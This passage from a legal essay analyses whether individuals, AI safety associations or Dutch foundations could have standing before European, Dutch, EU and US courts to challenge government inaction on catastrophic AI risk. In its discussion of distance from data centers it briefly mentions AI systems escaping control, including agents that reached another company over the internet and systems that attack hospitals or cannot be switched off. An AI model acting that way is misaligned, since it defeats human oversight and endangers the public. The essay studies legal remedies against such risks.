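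The ruling was controversial from the start. *Judges as Statesmen* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978) says in its subtitle that the Court "jumps standing hurdles" to uphold the Act. Justice Stevens, who agreed only with the result, thought the case depended on too delicate a chain of contingencies. His suspicion is understandable, because the Court could reassure the nuclear industry only by first finding that somebody had standing to challenge the Act.

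An American who lives near a data center could copy this strategy if Congress limited AI companies' liability for catastrophes. She would cite the turbines' smoke as her injury, and try to show that the limit caused it with testimony from the companies that they would not have built the data center otherwise. It would be much harder to use *Duke Power* against a failure to regulate AI. If she asked for compulsory safety tests on models, winning would not clean her air, because the company could run the tests and keep the turbines going. Extending the precedent is also risky because more recent decisions, such as the Supreme Court's in *DaimlerChrysler v Cuno* (2006), require plaintiffs to show standing separately for each claim and each remedy.

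### Whether Strasbourg would allow it

The European Court of Human Rights would probably not allow this strategy, because Article 34 requires an applicant to be the victim of the violation she complains about. A woman whose asthma gets worse because of a turbine may be the victim of a failure to control turbines, but it does not follow that she is the victim of a failure to control what an AI model does. An American plaintiff who has standing, by contrast, may attack a law for a reason unrelated to her injury, on the reasoning in *Duke Power*.

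The Court's practice supports this reading. It often accepts one complaint and rejects another by the same applicant. The surviving Maltese dockyard workers won under Article 8 but could not complain under Article 2 about a cancer they might develop later, even though asbestos was the source of both the existing harm and the feared one. A resident's asthma and an AI catastrophe are less closely linked, because they share only the data center.

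She could answer that the Court looks at the substance of a problem and sometimes requires wide-ranging measures. In *Cannavacciuolo* it told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and inform the public. Those measures would help nearly three million people who had not applied to the Court, but they all concerned the waste. A judgment about turbines might similarly improve the rules for every data center in the country without affecting any of the models.

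She would have the best chance if a single decision caused both problems. For example, a government that wanted to attract AI companies might exempt large data centers from all prior assessment, including of their emissions and of the systems that would run there. She could then complain that the state had approved a dangerous activity next to her home without finding out what the dangers were. *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v Norway* (2025) offers some support, because the Court said there that a state that licenses oil production should assess the emissions from burning the oil, even if it is burned abroad. She could argue that an assessment of a data center should likewise cover what its models do elsewhere.

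A government would have two good answers to this argument. First, the Norwegian ruling rests on the special features of climate change, and the Court found no violation. Second, the Court did not accept the individual applicants as victims, so a resident would still have to show that a model's distant effects threaten her in particular.

### Why distance from the building matters so little

Smoke thins as it spreads, and the blast from a drone weakens within a few hundred metres, so distance from a data center is a reasonable guide to who is most exposed to these dangers. The effects of an AI model do not weaken with distance. A company may train a model in Memphis, run copies on three continents and sell access to a customer in Lyon. If that customer uses it to make a pathogen, the people near him are in most danger at first, and residents across the road from the Memphis data center may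 be among the last to fall ill.

Living near a data center would also not make someone more vulnerable to a loss of control. OpenAI's agents reached the company Hugging Face through the internet in July 2026, and the distance to its computers would have made no difference. A patient on a ventilator in Lisbon is more exposed to a system that attacks hospitals than a healthy person who lives near the data center.

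A made-up example shows how little living near a data center might add to a person's risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance over ten years that an AI system causes a catastrophe that kills half the people in a country. A farmer 500 kilometres from the nearest data center and a woman who lives beside one each have a 1 in 200 chance of dying in it. If a possible attack on the data center adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for the woman, her total risk is about 0.2 percent higher than the farmer's, which is hardly enough to distinguish her complaint from his.

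Distance from a data center might matter in the unusual case where a government lost control of an AI system and decided to cut the power to a district or bomb the data center. Nearby residents could die in an attempt to save everybody else, and they would have a clear complaint if the state had no plan to evacuate them. But the system would probably have copies elsewhere, so a government might have to strike many sites at once, and residents near any one site could not know in advance whether it would be a target.

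A map of what a model can reach would be more useful to a claimant. If a government listed the hospitals, waterworks and power networks that connect to a dangerous system, the people who depend on them might argue that the list defines an exposed group, just as the Italian directives defined one. Many of these people would live far from any data center. Like the neighbours of the Swiss reactors, they would still have to prove that the danger was imminent.

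## AI safety associations

An individual, such as a transplant patient or a data center's neighbour, has to show that catastrophic AI risk threatens her in particular, but an association might not have to show this about anyone. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights let a Swiss association challenge Switzerland's climate policy on behalf of members whom the Court would not accept as victims. An AI safety association would want the same treatment, but the Court has since refused it to associations that complained about toxic waste.

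### How the Swiss association got a hearing

The Court is normally stricter with associations than with people. A group cannot die or fall ill, so in the Court's view it cannot exercise the right to life. It usually cannot complain for its members either, because they can bring their own cases. The Court made exceptions mainly for victims who had no other way to bring a case. In 2014, for example, it let a Romanian legal charity complain about the death in a psychiatric hospital of Valentin Câmpeanu, a young man with HIV and a severe learning disability who had no family.

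In the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the judges kept the rule that only human beings can suffer from the heat. But they accepted that an association could represent the people at risk without being a victim itself. To have this association standing, a group must:

- be lawfully established in the country concerned, or have standing to act there;
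- show that its statutes give it a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country, whether or not climate change is its only concern; and
- show that it is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people there whose lives, health or well-being climate change specifically threatens or harms.

The Court also considers why the group exists, whether it is non-profit, what it does in the country, who belongs to it, how openly it governs itself, and whether hearing it would serve the proper administration of justice. The people it represents do not have to pass the high-exposure test. In the Swiss case, the four individual women lost because they did not meet that test, but their association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, could proceed with much the same complaint. The Swiss courts' refusal to examine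 the women's case also helped the association.

In *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, Sefkow-Werner contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the "mostly formal criteria" for the association. A 75-year-old woman who cannot prove that heatwaves endanger her enough to meet the individual threshold can still get a court to consider the danger by joining a qualifying association.

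The European Court of Human Rights gave several reasons for treating climate change differently. Climate change is a "common concern of humankind", a phrase from the preamble to the UN climate treaty. Future generations will bear a growing share of the burden but have no say in today's decisions, and associations may be one of the few ways to represent them. Climate lawsuits involve difficult science and law, and cost more than most individuals can afford. Finally, nearly all the Council of Europe's members have ratified the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental groups wide access to the courts.

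The judges were also looking for a compromise, because accepting too many people as victims would let anyone use the courts to change climate policy, while accepting too few might let even an obvious government failure escape judicial review.

### What later climate cases add

In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights applied the new criteria generously in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Two organisations and six young people challenged ten licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea because Norway had not first assessed the effects of burning the oil. Three of the six were Sámi, an indigenous people whose way of life depends heavily on a stable climate. Most of the six described anxiety or grief about the climate, but none supplied a medical certificate. The Court rejected the six young people but accepted both organisations.

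Young Friends of the Earth has several thousand members aged 13 to 25. Greenpeace Nordic has no members, but it acts for its supporters, donors and other affected people in Norway, and the Court considered this enough. The organisations still lost because the Court found no violation of the right to respect for private and family life (*Judgment concerning Norway*, 2025).

A few weeks later, in *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights was less receptive to the association Global 2000. Austria officially recognises Global 2000 as an environmental organisation, a status that requires at least 100 members and three years of activity. The Court accepted that the association was lawfully established and protected the environment. But the Court could not tell whether the association defended human rights or represented the people at risk, because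 Global 2000 had submitted neither its statutes nor details of its membership.

The court left the question open and rejected Global 2000's complaint on other grounds. Global 2000 wanted a particular minister to ban fossil fuel sales under Austria's trade law, but the Convention does not entitle anyone to such a measure from an authority of their choice.

Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, calls this a denial of standing. That goes too far, but she is right that official recognition as an environmental group is not sufficient. Anna Lumerding and Melanie Maurer, in *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), find it odd that the Court doubted a group with members so soon after accepting one without any. The explanation may simply be paperwork, since the judges in the Norwegian case had the organisations' statutes.

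The Court issued five climate rulings in 2025 and still accepted no individual as a victim, according to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026). If Mr Müllner, the Austrian with multiple sclerosis, wins his case, associations may find it harder to argue that the Court must hear them because it rejects individual applicants.

### Why the Italian associations lost

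In *Cannavacciuolo*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected, by six votes to one, five associations that seemed to have a good claim to speak for the victims of the waste around Naples. Their founders, directors and members all lived in the polluted municipalities. The associations had denounced the dumping for years, lodged complaints and joined criminal cases against the people responsible. The Court praised this work, but their members could have applied in their own names, as other residents had, and nobody had argued that they were too vulnerable to do so. The Court added that it had created the 2024 exception because of "specific considerations relating to climate change", and that this case was "plainly not concerned" with climate change.

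A complaint about AI isn't about climate change either, so a government would quote this passage first. But two of the seven judges thought the distinction was weak. Judge Krenc voted with the majority because he thought the established case law required it, but admitted to "a certain bewilderment". Pollution on that scale, he wrote, also spreads unpredictably and burdens later generations. Judge Serghides dissented, arguing that the 2024 judgment did not rule out special considerations in other kinds of cases, and that waste, like greenhouse gases, crosses borders and requires changes throughout the economy.

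Judge Krenc also explained the exception in a way that could help an AI safety group. He thought the Court had let associations bring climate cases because its rules for individuals were so strict that hardly anyone else could. That problem did not arise in the Italian case, because individual residents could bring it themselves.

AI is closer to the Swiss situation. If the Court would reject both a healthy teacher and a transplant patient, rejecting their association too might leave nobody able to complain. The government could reply that no patient with good medical evidence has yet tried, so the lack of an eligible applicant is only a prediction. An association would therefore have a stronger case if some of its members had applied to the Court with it, or had already lost their own cases.

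### How AI compares with climate change

An AI catastrophe could be as global as climate change, since a pathogen or a runaway system would cross borders. Governments partly acknowledged this in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the declaration is not binding, and AI has no worldwide equivalent of the climate treaty, which almost every state has joined. That treaty calls climate change a common concern of humankind and commits its members to act on it.

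The argument about future people is less straightforward. If an AI catastrophe left survivors, their descendants might live in a ruined society or under systems that nobody could switch off. Those descendants have no vote today, like the people who will inherit a hotter planet. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no later generations would exist to bear a burden. Many philosophers would call the loss of all future lives the worst part of extinction, but the Court has said that a state's legal obligations under the Convention extend to people alive now.

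The Court also worried that today's voters might leave the burden of climate change to their grandchildren. Many people who fear AI expect a disaster within years or decades, which would also harm today's voters. A government could say that these voters have every reason to protect themselves by voting. The association might answer that competition between companies and countries can encourage short-term decisions even when the danger is close.

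AI is as complex as climate change. A claimant would need experts in machine learning, biology or computer security, and would have to explain test results that companies often keep secret. Few individuals could afford this. However, the Italian waste case was also complicated, and the Court ruled against the five associations even though the environmental law group ClientEarth had told it that people harmed by pollution often lack the technical and financial means to defend their rights.

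AI compares worst on the legal framework. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, requires states that join to manage AI's risks to human rights and to provide remedies, but it does not give campaign groups a right to sue. The EU's AI Act lets anyone report a suspected breach to a regulator, and approved consumer bodies can bring collective actions against companies that break it. These rules help people enforce the existing law but are little use to a group that thinks the law is too weak.

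This gap does not necessarily prevent an AI safety association from suing. The European Court of Human Rights said that the Aarhus Convention does not cover climate litigation, but still used it, along with surveys of national law, as evidence that European states accept environmental lawsuits by associations. AI safety associations have no similar practice to cite.

AI would not fit neatly into either of the categories the Court used when it contrasted climate change with ordinary pollution. With ordinary pollution, a judge can usually identify both the source and the people at risk. Greenhouse gases come from homes, farms and cars everywhere, and affect whole populations. The most dangerous AI systems come from a handful of companies, so a regulator can find the source as easily as it can find a factory, but the possible victims are as hard to identify as those of climate change.

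A chamber of seven judges would probably follow *Cannavacciuolo* and reject the association's application. Another exception would probably have to come from the Grand Chamber, the 17-judge formation that decided the Swiss case.

### Four AI safety organisations

Some existing groups would be better placed than others if the Court extended the exception. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safely. Its international organisation is a Dutch foundation, a legal form that cannot have members, but PauseAI has volunteers and national groups in several countries. The Existential Risk Observatory, another Dutch foundation, tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate.

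ControlAI is a British non-profit that briefs politicians about the danger and encourages the public to contact them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is an American non-profit that uses the law to reduce risks from new technologies.

The three European groups should easily be able to show that they are lawfully established, at least in their home countries. LASST is the only one of the four that specialises in legal work, but it would need a European branch or some other right to act in the country it wanted to challenge. It could more easily help a local group prepare a case.

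All four would find the purpose requirement harder to meet. They exist to prevent a catastrophe, which would protect people's lives, but none presents itself mainly as a human rights organisation. After the Austrian decision, a group could not safely assume that the judges would connect preventing a catastrophe with defending human rights. The Existential Risk Observatory would have the most difficulty, because it informs the public about a danger rather than defending particular people against it.

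It is also unclear whom these groups represent. After *Greenpeace Nordic*, a foundation without members might qualify if it shows that it acts for supporters and other people at risk. But Greenpeace had a long record of activity in Norway, including other lawsuits. A young organisation with a few employees and a mailing list would look less representative. ControlAI could point to the people who use its website to write to their lawmakers, although someone who sends an e-mail has not necessarily asked the group to go to court for her.

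PauseAI's national groups are probably the most promising because they can recruit local members and adopt their own statutes. They would have to be careful about asking for a pause in AI development, because the Court leaves states a wide choice of means and a pause is a particular measure, like the ban on fossil fuels that Global 2000 sought. A group would do better to complain that its government has no adequate system for assessing and controlling dangerous models.

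### An association designed for the purpose

It might be easier to found a new association than to adapt an old one. Greenpeace helped older Swiss women set up theirs in 2016 with a lawsuit in mind, and the Court did not count this against them. An AI equivalent might consist of transplant patients, dialysis patients and people who use ventilators at home. They could use medical records to prove that they face more specific threats than the general public, even if none of them would qualify as a victim alone.

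An AI safety association's statutes should state that it defends, including in court, the lives and health of its members and other people in the country against threats from advanced AI. It could also act for the general public and future generations, as the Swiss association does. It should elect its leaders, publish its accounts and do some work besides litigation. It should then bring the case in the national courts and file these documents when it applies to the European Court of Human Rights.

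If the national courts accepted the association, this would help it later before the European Court of Human Rights. In Mr Câmpeanu's case, the Court gave considerable weight to the Romanian authorities' decision to let the charity act for him. Judge Krenc relied on this in the Italian judgment to argue that the Court should hesitate to turn away a group that national judges have found suitable.

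A well-designed association could have standing without showing that any one member is at exceptional risk, but it would still have to prove that AI threatens people's lives. The Court has also not yet decided a climate association's complaint under Article 2, since it considered both the Swiss and the Norwegian cases under Article 8.

An AI association should therefore rely on both Article 2 and Article 8. In *Hardy and Maile v the United Kingdom* (2012), the Court accepted that Article 8 applied to people living near two liquefied gas terminals because an accident might harm them, although it found no violation. A possible accident is easier to show than a real and imminent risk to life, but the terminals were nearby and the danger of a gas explosion was well known.

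### Complaints in an association's own name

An association can also complain about violations of its own rights. It cannot fall ill, but officials can refuse it a document or a judge can deny it a fair hearing. Peters says environmental groups may be able to bring their own complaints about access to information, access to a court and the right to a remedy. In the Italian case, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished refusing to give an association existing information, which can make the association a victim, from failing to warn residents about the waste, which affects the residents.

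If a government tests whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen and refuses to give the results to an AI safety group, the group could argue that it needs them for its work as a public watchdog. It would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely or that anyone is at special risk. The government might cite national security or trade secrets, and it would have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker. Winning would get the group documents without making models safer, but the documents might contain evidence the group needed for its next case.

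### The Dutch route

PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory could sue in their home country, the Netherlands, where the courts are more receptive. The Dutch Civil Code allows a foundation or association to sue to protect the similar interests of other people, even the whole population, if its statutes cover those interests. A foundation that sued over cruise missiles in the 1980s lost, but not because too many people shared the danger.

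Urgenda, an environmental foundation, used this rule to sue the Dutch government over climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention. The government objected that Urgenda could not have taken the case to Strasbourg because it was not a victim. The judges replied that Article 34 governs applications to the Strasbourg court, while the right to sue in the Netherlands is a matter of Dutch law.

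Two other parts of the judgment would help an AI safety foundation. The Supreme Court held that the state's duty to protect life can extend to the population as a whole. It also held that a risk can be "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm might not occur for decades. A Dutch judge applying this to AI would therefore not need to know when a catastrophe would happen.

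The foundation would struggle more with the evidence and the remedy. The Dutch government accepted the climate science and had once aimed for a 30 percent cut. International reports and climate conferences had repeatedly called for developed countries to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent, so the court could order the lowest figure without inventing a target. AI safety has no agreed minimum. A judge might order the government to assess the danger or draw up a plan, but would hesitate to choose a limit on the size of models.

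The Netherlands has also made collective lawsuits harder to bring. Since 2020 a foundation has had to show that it is sufficiently representative, meet detailed rules on supervision, funding and the participation of the people it represents, and try to negotiate before it sues. Judges can relax several of these rules if a group pursues an idealistic aim and does not ask for damages, and an AI safety foundation could easily meet both conditions.

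Public-interest groups can still use the procedure. In 2024 a court in The Hague allowed Greenpeace to bring a climate case for the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, but turned away the individual islanders who had joined it. Greenpeace largely won in January 2026.

For these reasons, a Dutch foundation probably has the best chance of getting a European court to consider whether a government must do more about catastrophic AI risk. The foundation would have to show that its statutes and its actual work aim to protect people in the Netherlands, and the Existential Risk Observatory might need to amend its statutes first. The government would surely argue that politicians should decide how to regulate AI. It lost with a similar argument in *Urgenda*, but that case concerned an emissions target that much of the world had already endorsed.

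### Interest and expertise in American courts

LASST would find the federal courts in its own country much less receptive. In *Sierra Club v Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club asked the US Supreme Court to let it sue, as a representative of the public, over Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The club had campaigned for the mountains since the nineteenth century, but it deliberately did not claim that the resort would affect any of its members. The Court ruled four to three that an organisation's interest in a problem is not enough to let it sue, however long it has held that interest and however well qualified it is.

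After the ruling, the Sierra Club amended its complaint to say that its members hiked and camped in the valley. The case continued, and Disney never built the resort. An AI safety group would find this approach harder to copy, because a possible AI catastrophe has no particular site that its members can say they visit.

Since a 1977 case about apple advertising, an American association has been able to sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the lawsuit relates to the association's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. This is almost the reverse of the Swiss rule, under which an association may succeed even where every member would fail. To challenge a federal agency's inaction on AI, LASST or a similar group would first have to find a member with a concrete and imminent injury that the court could remedy. It would then face most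 of the problems that defeated Hunt's case in Hawaii.

The Supreme Court confirmed its strict approach in *FDA v Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion, who neither used nor prescribed the abortion drug mifepristone, challenged the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make it easier to obtain. The associations said that these decisions had forced them to spend money on their own studies and on informing the public. The Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against a policy it dislikes. AI safety groups do much the same work, so spending money on it would not give them standing either.

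The doctors also argued that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Supreme Court replied that this was no reason to let them sue, because some disputes belong in politics. Judge Krenc thought a similar worry had persuaded the Strasbourg court to admit climate associations. An AI safety group would rely on that worry in Europe, but the argument would fail in an American federal court.

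## Whether a risk to everyone rules out a claim by anyone

If the European Court of Human Rights would turn away the teacher, the transplant patient and perhaps their association too, it may be that nobody can complain to it about an AI catastrophe in advance. For extinction-level risk, a government could defend that result with a short argument that applies to every applicant, whatever her health or address:

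1. The alleged violation must affect the applicant personally.
2. Belonging to a class of people at risk does not make her a victim if the class includes virtually anybody.
3. Extinction-level risk threatens everybody.
4. So nobody is a victim of it.

The European Court of Human Rights sometimes accepts people as potential victims because they belong to a class with "a legitimate personal interest" in ending the situation they complain about. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it refused to do this for climate change, because everyone could claim such an interest and the class "would therefore not work as a limiting criterion" (paragraph 485).

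There are serious reasons for this result, but it seems perverse. If a government carelessly endangered every village in the country, nobody could bring a claim against it, even though the villagers could if it had endangered only one village.

### Why judges might leave a shared danger to voters

Antonin Scalia gave the best-known reason for rejecting claims about risks that everyone shares in a 1983 essay, *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*, three years before he joined the US Supreme Court. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, which can protect itself by voting. On this view, someone who shares a danger with all her fellow citizens has the least need of a court, because they all have the same reason to vote against it.

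*KlimaSeniorinnen* contains a milder version of the same idea. Action on climate change requires legislation in many areas, so in a democracy it depends on elected politicians. The European Court of Human Rights said that judges cannot replace them. The Court accepted that climate change may pose "existential risks for humankind" in the longer term, but it thought that fighting climate change still involves short-term conflicts of interest, and that weighing them is mainly a task for democratic politics. A government would quote this passage in an AI case. Strict rules on AI would also have drawbacks, such as slower medical research, and voters may reasonably disagree about how much to give up for safety.

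The Strasbourg Court also described its function as "by definition reactive rather than proactive". It normally judges what a state has already done to someone. Ministries and parliaments are better at deciding which future dangers to guard against, and they can hire more engineers than the Court can.

These are good reasons for caution, but they do not clearly justify refusing to hear the complaint. The Court said in the same judgment that democracy is more than the will of the majority, and that a policy affecting someone's Convention rights is no longer only a political matter. The Court can still decide such cases, but it owes "substantial deference" to national policy-makers. A deferential court can hear an applicant, ask whether her government has taken any reasonable precautions, and rule against her if it has. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court already does much the same.

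Elections also work best for mistakes that voters can survive. If people underestimate the danger of floods, they can elect someone to build higher walls after the first flood, but after an extinction there would be no voters left to correct the mistake.

### Whether a victim has to stand out

The government's argument also has a logical gap. In paragraph 485, the Court held that belonging to a class that includes everyone does not prove that someone is a victim, but it did not hold that nobody in such a class can be one. It had just accepted that climate change may directly affect everyone, or put everyone at real risk, and it then created the high-exposure test so that some of those people could still qualify.

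The wording of that test concerns how exposed the applicant is and how badly she needs protection, and does not mention other people. A prison cannot defend keeping someone in a dangerously cold cell by showing that all the other cells are just as cold. Likewise, a serious threat to the teacher's life is no less serious because it also threatens her neighbours. On this reading, everyone could pass the test for extinction-level risk if the risk were high enough.

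Kilian Schayani seems to read the test similarly in *No Global Climate Justice from this Court* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024). He thinks hardly anyone living in Europe can pass it, because Europeans can usually adapt to the heat, but that the people most exposed to climate change in poorer parts of the world would pass. Those are large populations, so he evidently does not think a victim must be unusual.

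People outside Europe cannot use the test because of a decision the Court gave on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people from Portugal complained about the climate policies of their own country and 32 others. The Court held that the other 32 states owed them no human rights obligations, since otherwise each state might owe such obligations to people almost anywhere. If it applied this rule to AI, a teacher in Lisbon could not complain that Britain had failed to regulate a laboratory in London. But the rule weakens the objection about numbers, since no government would face claims from the whole of humanity.

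Angela Hefti, who contributed to the Swiss women's application, reads the test differently. In the Harvard Law School Human Rights Program paper *Intersectionality and Standing in Climate-Related Human Rights Cases*, she suggests that applicants use overlapping disadvantages, such as age, gender and disability, to describe "a unique group of applicants that is most at risk". The judgment gives this reading some support, because the Court said it would rely on "distinguishing criteria" and its factors include whether the risk is local or general.

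The Court's later decisions support the same conclusion. After the Austrian case *Fliegenschnee*, ECHR Blog (2025) concluded that evidence of generalized climate risks is not enough and that the Court also expects medical evidence of how severely each applicant is affected. This requirement would make little sense for someone who fears extinction, because a doctor could confirm only that she, like everyone else, can die.

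The judges probably intended applicants to stand out, because they designed the test to limit the number of victims. However, they had in mind a danger that is much worse for some people than for others, and they have not had to decide how the test applies to one that is extremely severe for everyone equally. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Court in *Fliegenschnee* linked victim status to a serious, real and sufficiently identifiable threat to an individual's life. An applicant could argue that a threat to everyone's life is such a threat to each individual.

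### Surveillance of a whole population

The European Court of Human Rights has previously accepted claimants from a class that included almost everyone. In *Klass* (1978), German law allowed the authorities to monitor anyone's post and telephone calls. At the hearing, the government said it had never monitored the applicants. The Court held that this did not affect their status as victims, because the law directly affected everyone who used the post or the telephone.

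The judges gave two reasons. People who know that the state may be listening speak less freely, so the threat of surveillance already interferes with their private lives. And if the Court had insisted on proof of secret surveillance, the right to private life might have been "reduced to a nullity" for practical purposes. (The applicants still lost, because the Court found that the law contained adequate safeguards.)

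Roman Zakharov, a Russian journalist, complained about a system that let the security services intercept any mobile phone call. He argued that his work put him at greater risk than other people. In *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that he did not need to show this, because the system covered all users of Russian mobile networks and Russian law gave them no effective way to challenge it. If Russian law had provided an effective remedy, he would have had to show that his personal situation put him at risk.

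These judgments show that the ban on an *actio popularis* does not exclude claims that almost anybody could make. In *Klass*, one of the leading authorities for that ban, the judges saw the applicants as defending their own privacy, even though everyone else in the country could have done the same.

The European Court of Human Rights has also been inconsistent about other large classes. It mentions a man who could challenge random police searches in part of central Amsterdam because he might reasonably want to go there. In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v Ireland* (1992), it let two women challenge a ban on information about foreign abortion clinics because they were of child-bearing age, but being of child-bearing age was not enough for the Polish women in 2023. In 2017 it decided that being a Greek voter did not entitle someone to complain about a ban on publishing opinion polls.

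A government would argue that the surveillance cases concern state action, while a complaint about AI concerns a failure to act. It could cite *Casarini v Italy* (2024), the closest authority on the point, in which the applicant said that the authorities had not protected his personal data in a tax database from misuse. The Court refused to apply the surveillance rules because it did not consider the situations comparable.

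Still, the difference between acting and failing to act is at most a partial explanation. A state normally breaches a positive obligation by doing too little, and Switzerland lost *KlimaSeniorinnen* because of gaps in its climate rules. A better distinction is that surveillance changes how people behave now. Someone who never thinks about AI can live normally under weak AI laws until a catastrophe, so the first reason in *Klass* does not help her. The second reason still helps her, because the right to life would also offer little protection against extinction if nobody could rely on it in time. The Court has never decided whether the second reason is enough on its own.

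### Germany, the European Union and the United States

On 24 March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to the country's climate law in *Neubauer and Others v Germany*. The complainants were mostly young people, some living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The judges held that a person's own rights can be affected even if a very large number of other people are affected too. A complainant generally does not have to show that something sets her apart from everybody else.

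The complainants then lost on the duty to protect life and health, because the state had not clearly done too little. They won because the law allowed Germany to use up so much of its remaining emissions budget by 2030 that the young complainants might later face drastic limits on their freedom. An AI claimant would find it hard to use this argument, because weak AI laws do not commit the state to restricting her freedom later. *Neubauer* would help her answer the objection that the risk affects everyone, but she would still need a coherent account of the danger, which the collider's opponent could not provide.

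One day later, the Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite view in *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021). This Luxembourg court, which is separate from the one in Strasbourg, hears challenges to EU laws. More than 30 people from several countries and an association of young Sámi had argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak.

They lost because of a rule from a 1963 case about clementines. Plaumann, a German importer, wanted to challenge a decision that kept the customs duty on the fruit high. The EU treaties let private parties challenge a measure not addressed to them only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The court decided that a measure is of individual concern to an applicant only if it affects him because of something that distinguishes him from everyone else. Plaumann lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

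The *Carvalho* applicants argued that climate change harms each person differently, but the judges held that this did not distinguish any of them in the way required to bring a claim. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* describes the applicants' objection, known as the Plaumann paradox, that the more serious the damage and the more people it affects, the less protection the court offers. By that reasoning, it would offer the least protection against human extinction.

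This rule is the court's own interpretation of the treaty. In the early 2000s one of its legal advisers, Advocate General Francis Jacobs, proposed asking only whether a measure has a substantial adverse effect on the applicant's interests. As *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* recounts, a lower EU court then adopted a more generous test, but the Court of Justice kept the old rule and said only the member states could relax it, by changing the treaty. In a recent case about flavoured tobacco, the Court of Justice declined another adviser's suggestion to apply the rule more flexibly.

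Anyone who asked the Luxembourg court to strike down part of the EU's AI Act as too weak would face the *Plaumann* rule on "individual concern". The rule is less relevant in Strasbourg, because the Convention does not use that term. People blocked by the rule can sometimes still challenge an EU law indirectly in a national court, which can ask the Luxembourg court whether the law is valid.

The US Supreme Court has said several times that a claim does not fail just because many people share the harm, although the judge in *Hunt v OpenAI* seemed closer to *Plaumann* in objecting that Hunt's fears did not distinguish him from other residents of Hawaii. In *United States v SCRAP* (1973), law students complained that higher railway freight charges would discourage recycling and leave more litter in the parks they used. The Court let them sue, reasoning that if it refused people who had really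 suffered harm because many others had suffered it too, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". Later judges have treated *SCRAP* as an outer limit on who can sue, mainly because the link between freight charges and litter was so weak.

A concrete harm can support a lawsuit even if many people share it. In *Federal Election Commission v Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted a lobbying organisation to publish details of its finances, and the Supreme Court accepted that being denied this information harmed them, although it harmed other voters equally. The Court said that when it had refused to hear widely shared complaints, the harm had usually also been abstract, as when people simply wanted the government to obey the law.

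In the climate case *Juliana v United States*, twenty-one young people sued the federal government. In 2020 an appeals court agreed that some of them had suffered concrete injuries, no matter how many other people had too. It dismissed the case by two votes to one because it did not think judges could order an adequate remedy. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences as an asteroid approaches. The analogy fits a claim about extinction from AI well, but astronomers can show a court where an asteroid is going, and the course of AI risk is harder to show.

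### How large each person's risk is

The American objection to shared complaints goes back to *Frothingham v Mellon* (1923), in which a taxpayer challenged a federal spending programme. The Supreme Court said that she shared her interest in public funds with millions of others and that this interest was "comparatively minute and indeterminable". That reasoning makes sense for money, because if a government wastes a million dollars in a country of a hundred million taxpayers, each loses one cent.

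Some risks of death become smaller for each person as more people share them. If a poisoner puts a lethal dose in one random bottle of water in a country where ten million people each drink one bottle, each person has a one in ten million chance of drinking it. In a country with twice as many people, the chance would be half as large. But extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it is the same as the chance that it happens, no matter how many people share the risk.

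Assume, for illustration, that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. If the risk is the same every year, each person has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it in any one year. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. This guidance suggests that a risk of death imposed on a member of the public for the benefit of society becomes intolerable at about 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the assumed AI risk.

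The table converts the two median forecasts from the 2022 tournament (3 percent and 0.38 percent by 2100) in the same way. It spreads each forecast evenly over 78 years, although few forecasters would expect the risk to be constant.

| Risk or limit | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Illustration: 1 percent over ten years | about 1 in 1,000 |
| AI specialists' median estimate | about 1 in 2,600 |
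| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters' median estimate | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Level that Britain treats as broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is about fifty times the level that the British regulator considers broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, the regulator expects whoever creates the risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. It also does not relax its standards when more people share a danger. It suggests that a major industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the chance of it happening exceeds about 1 in 5,000 a year.

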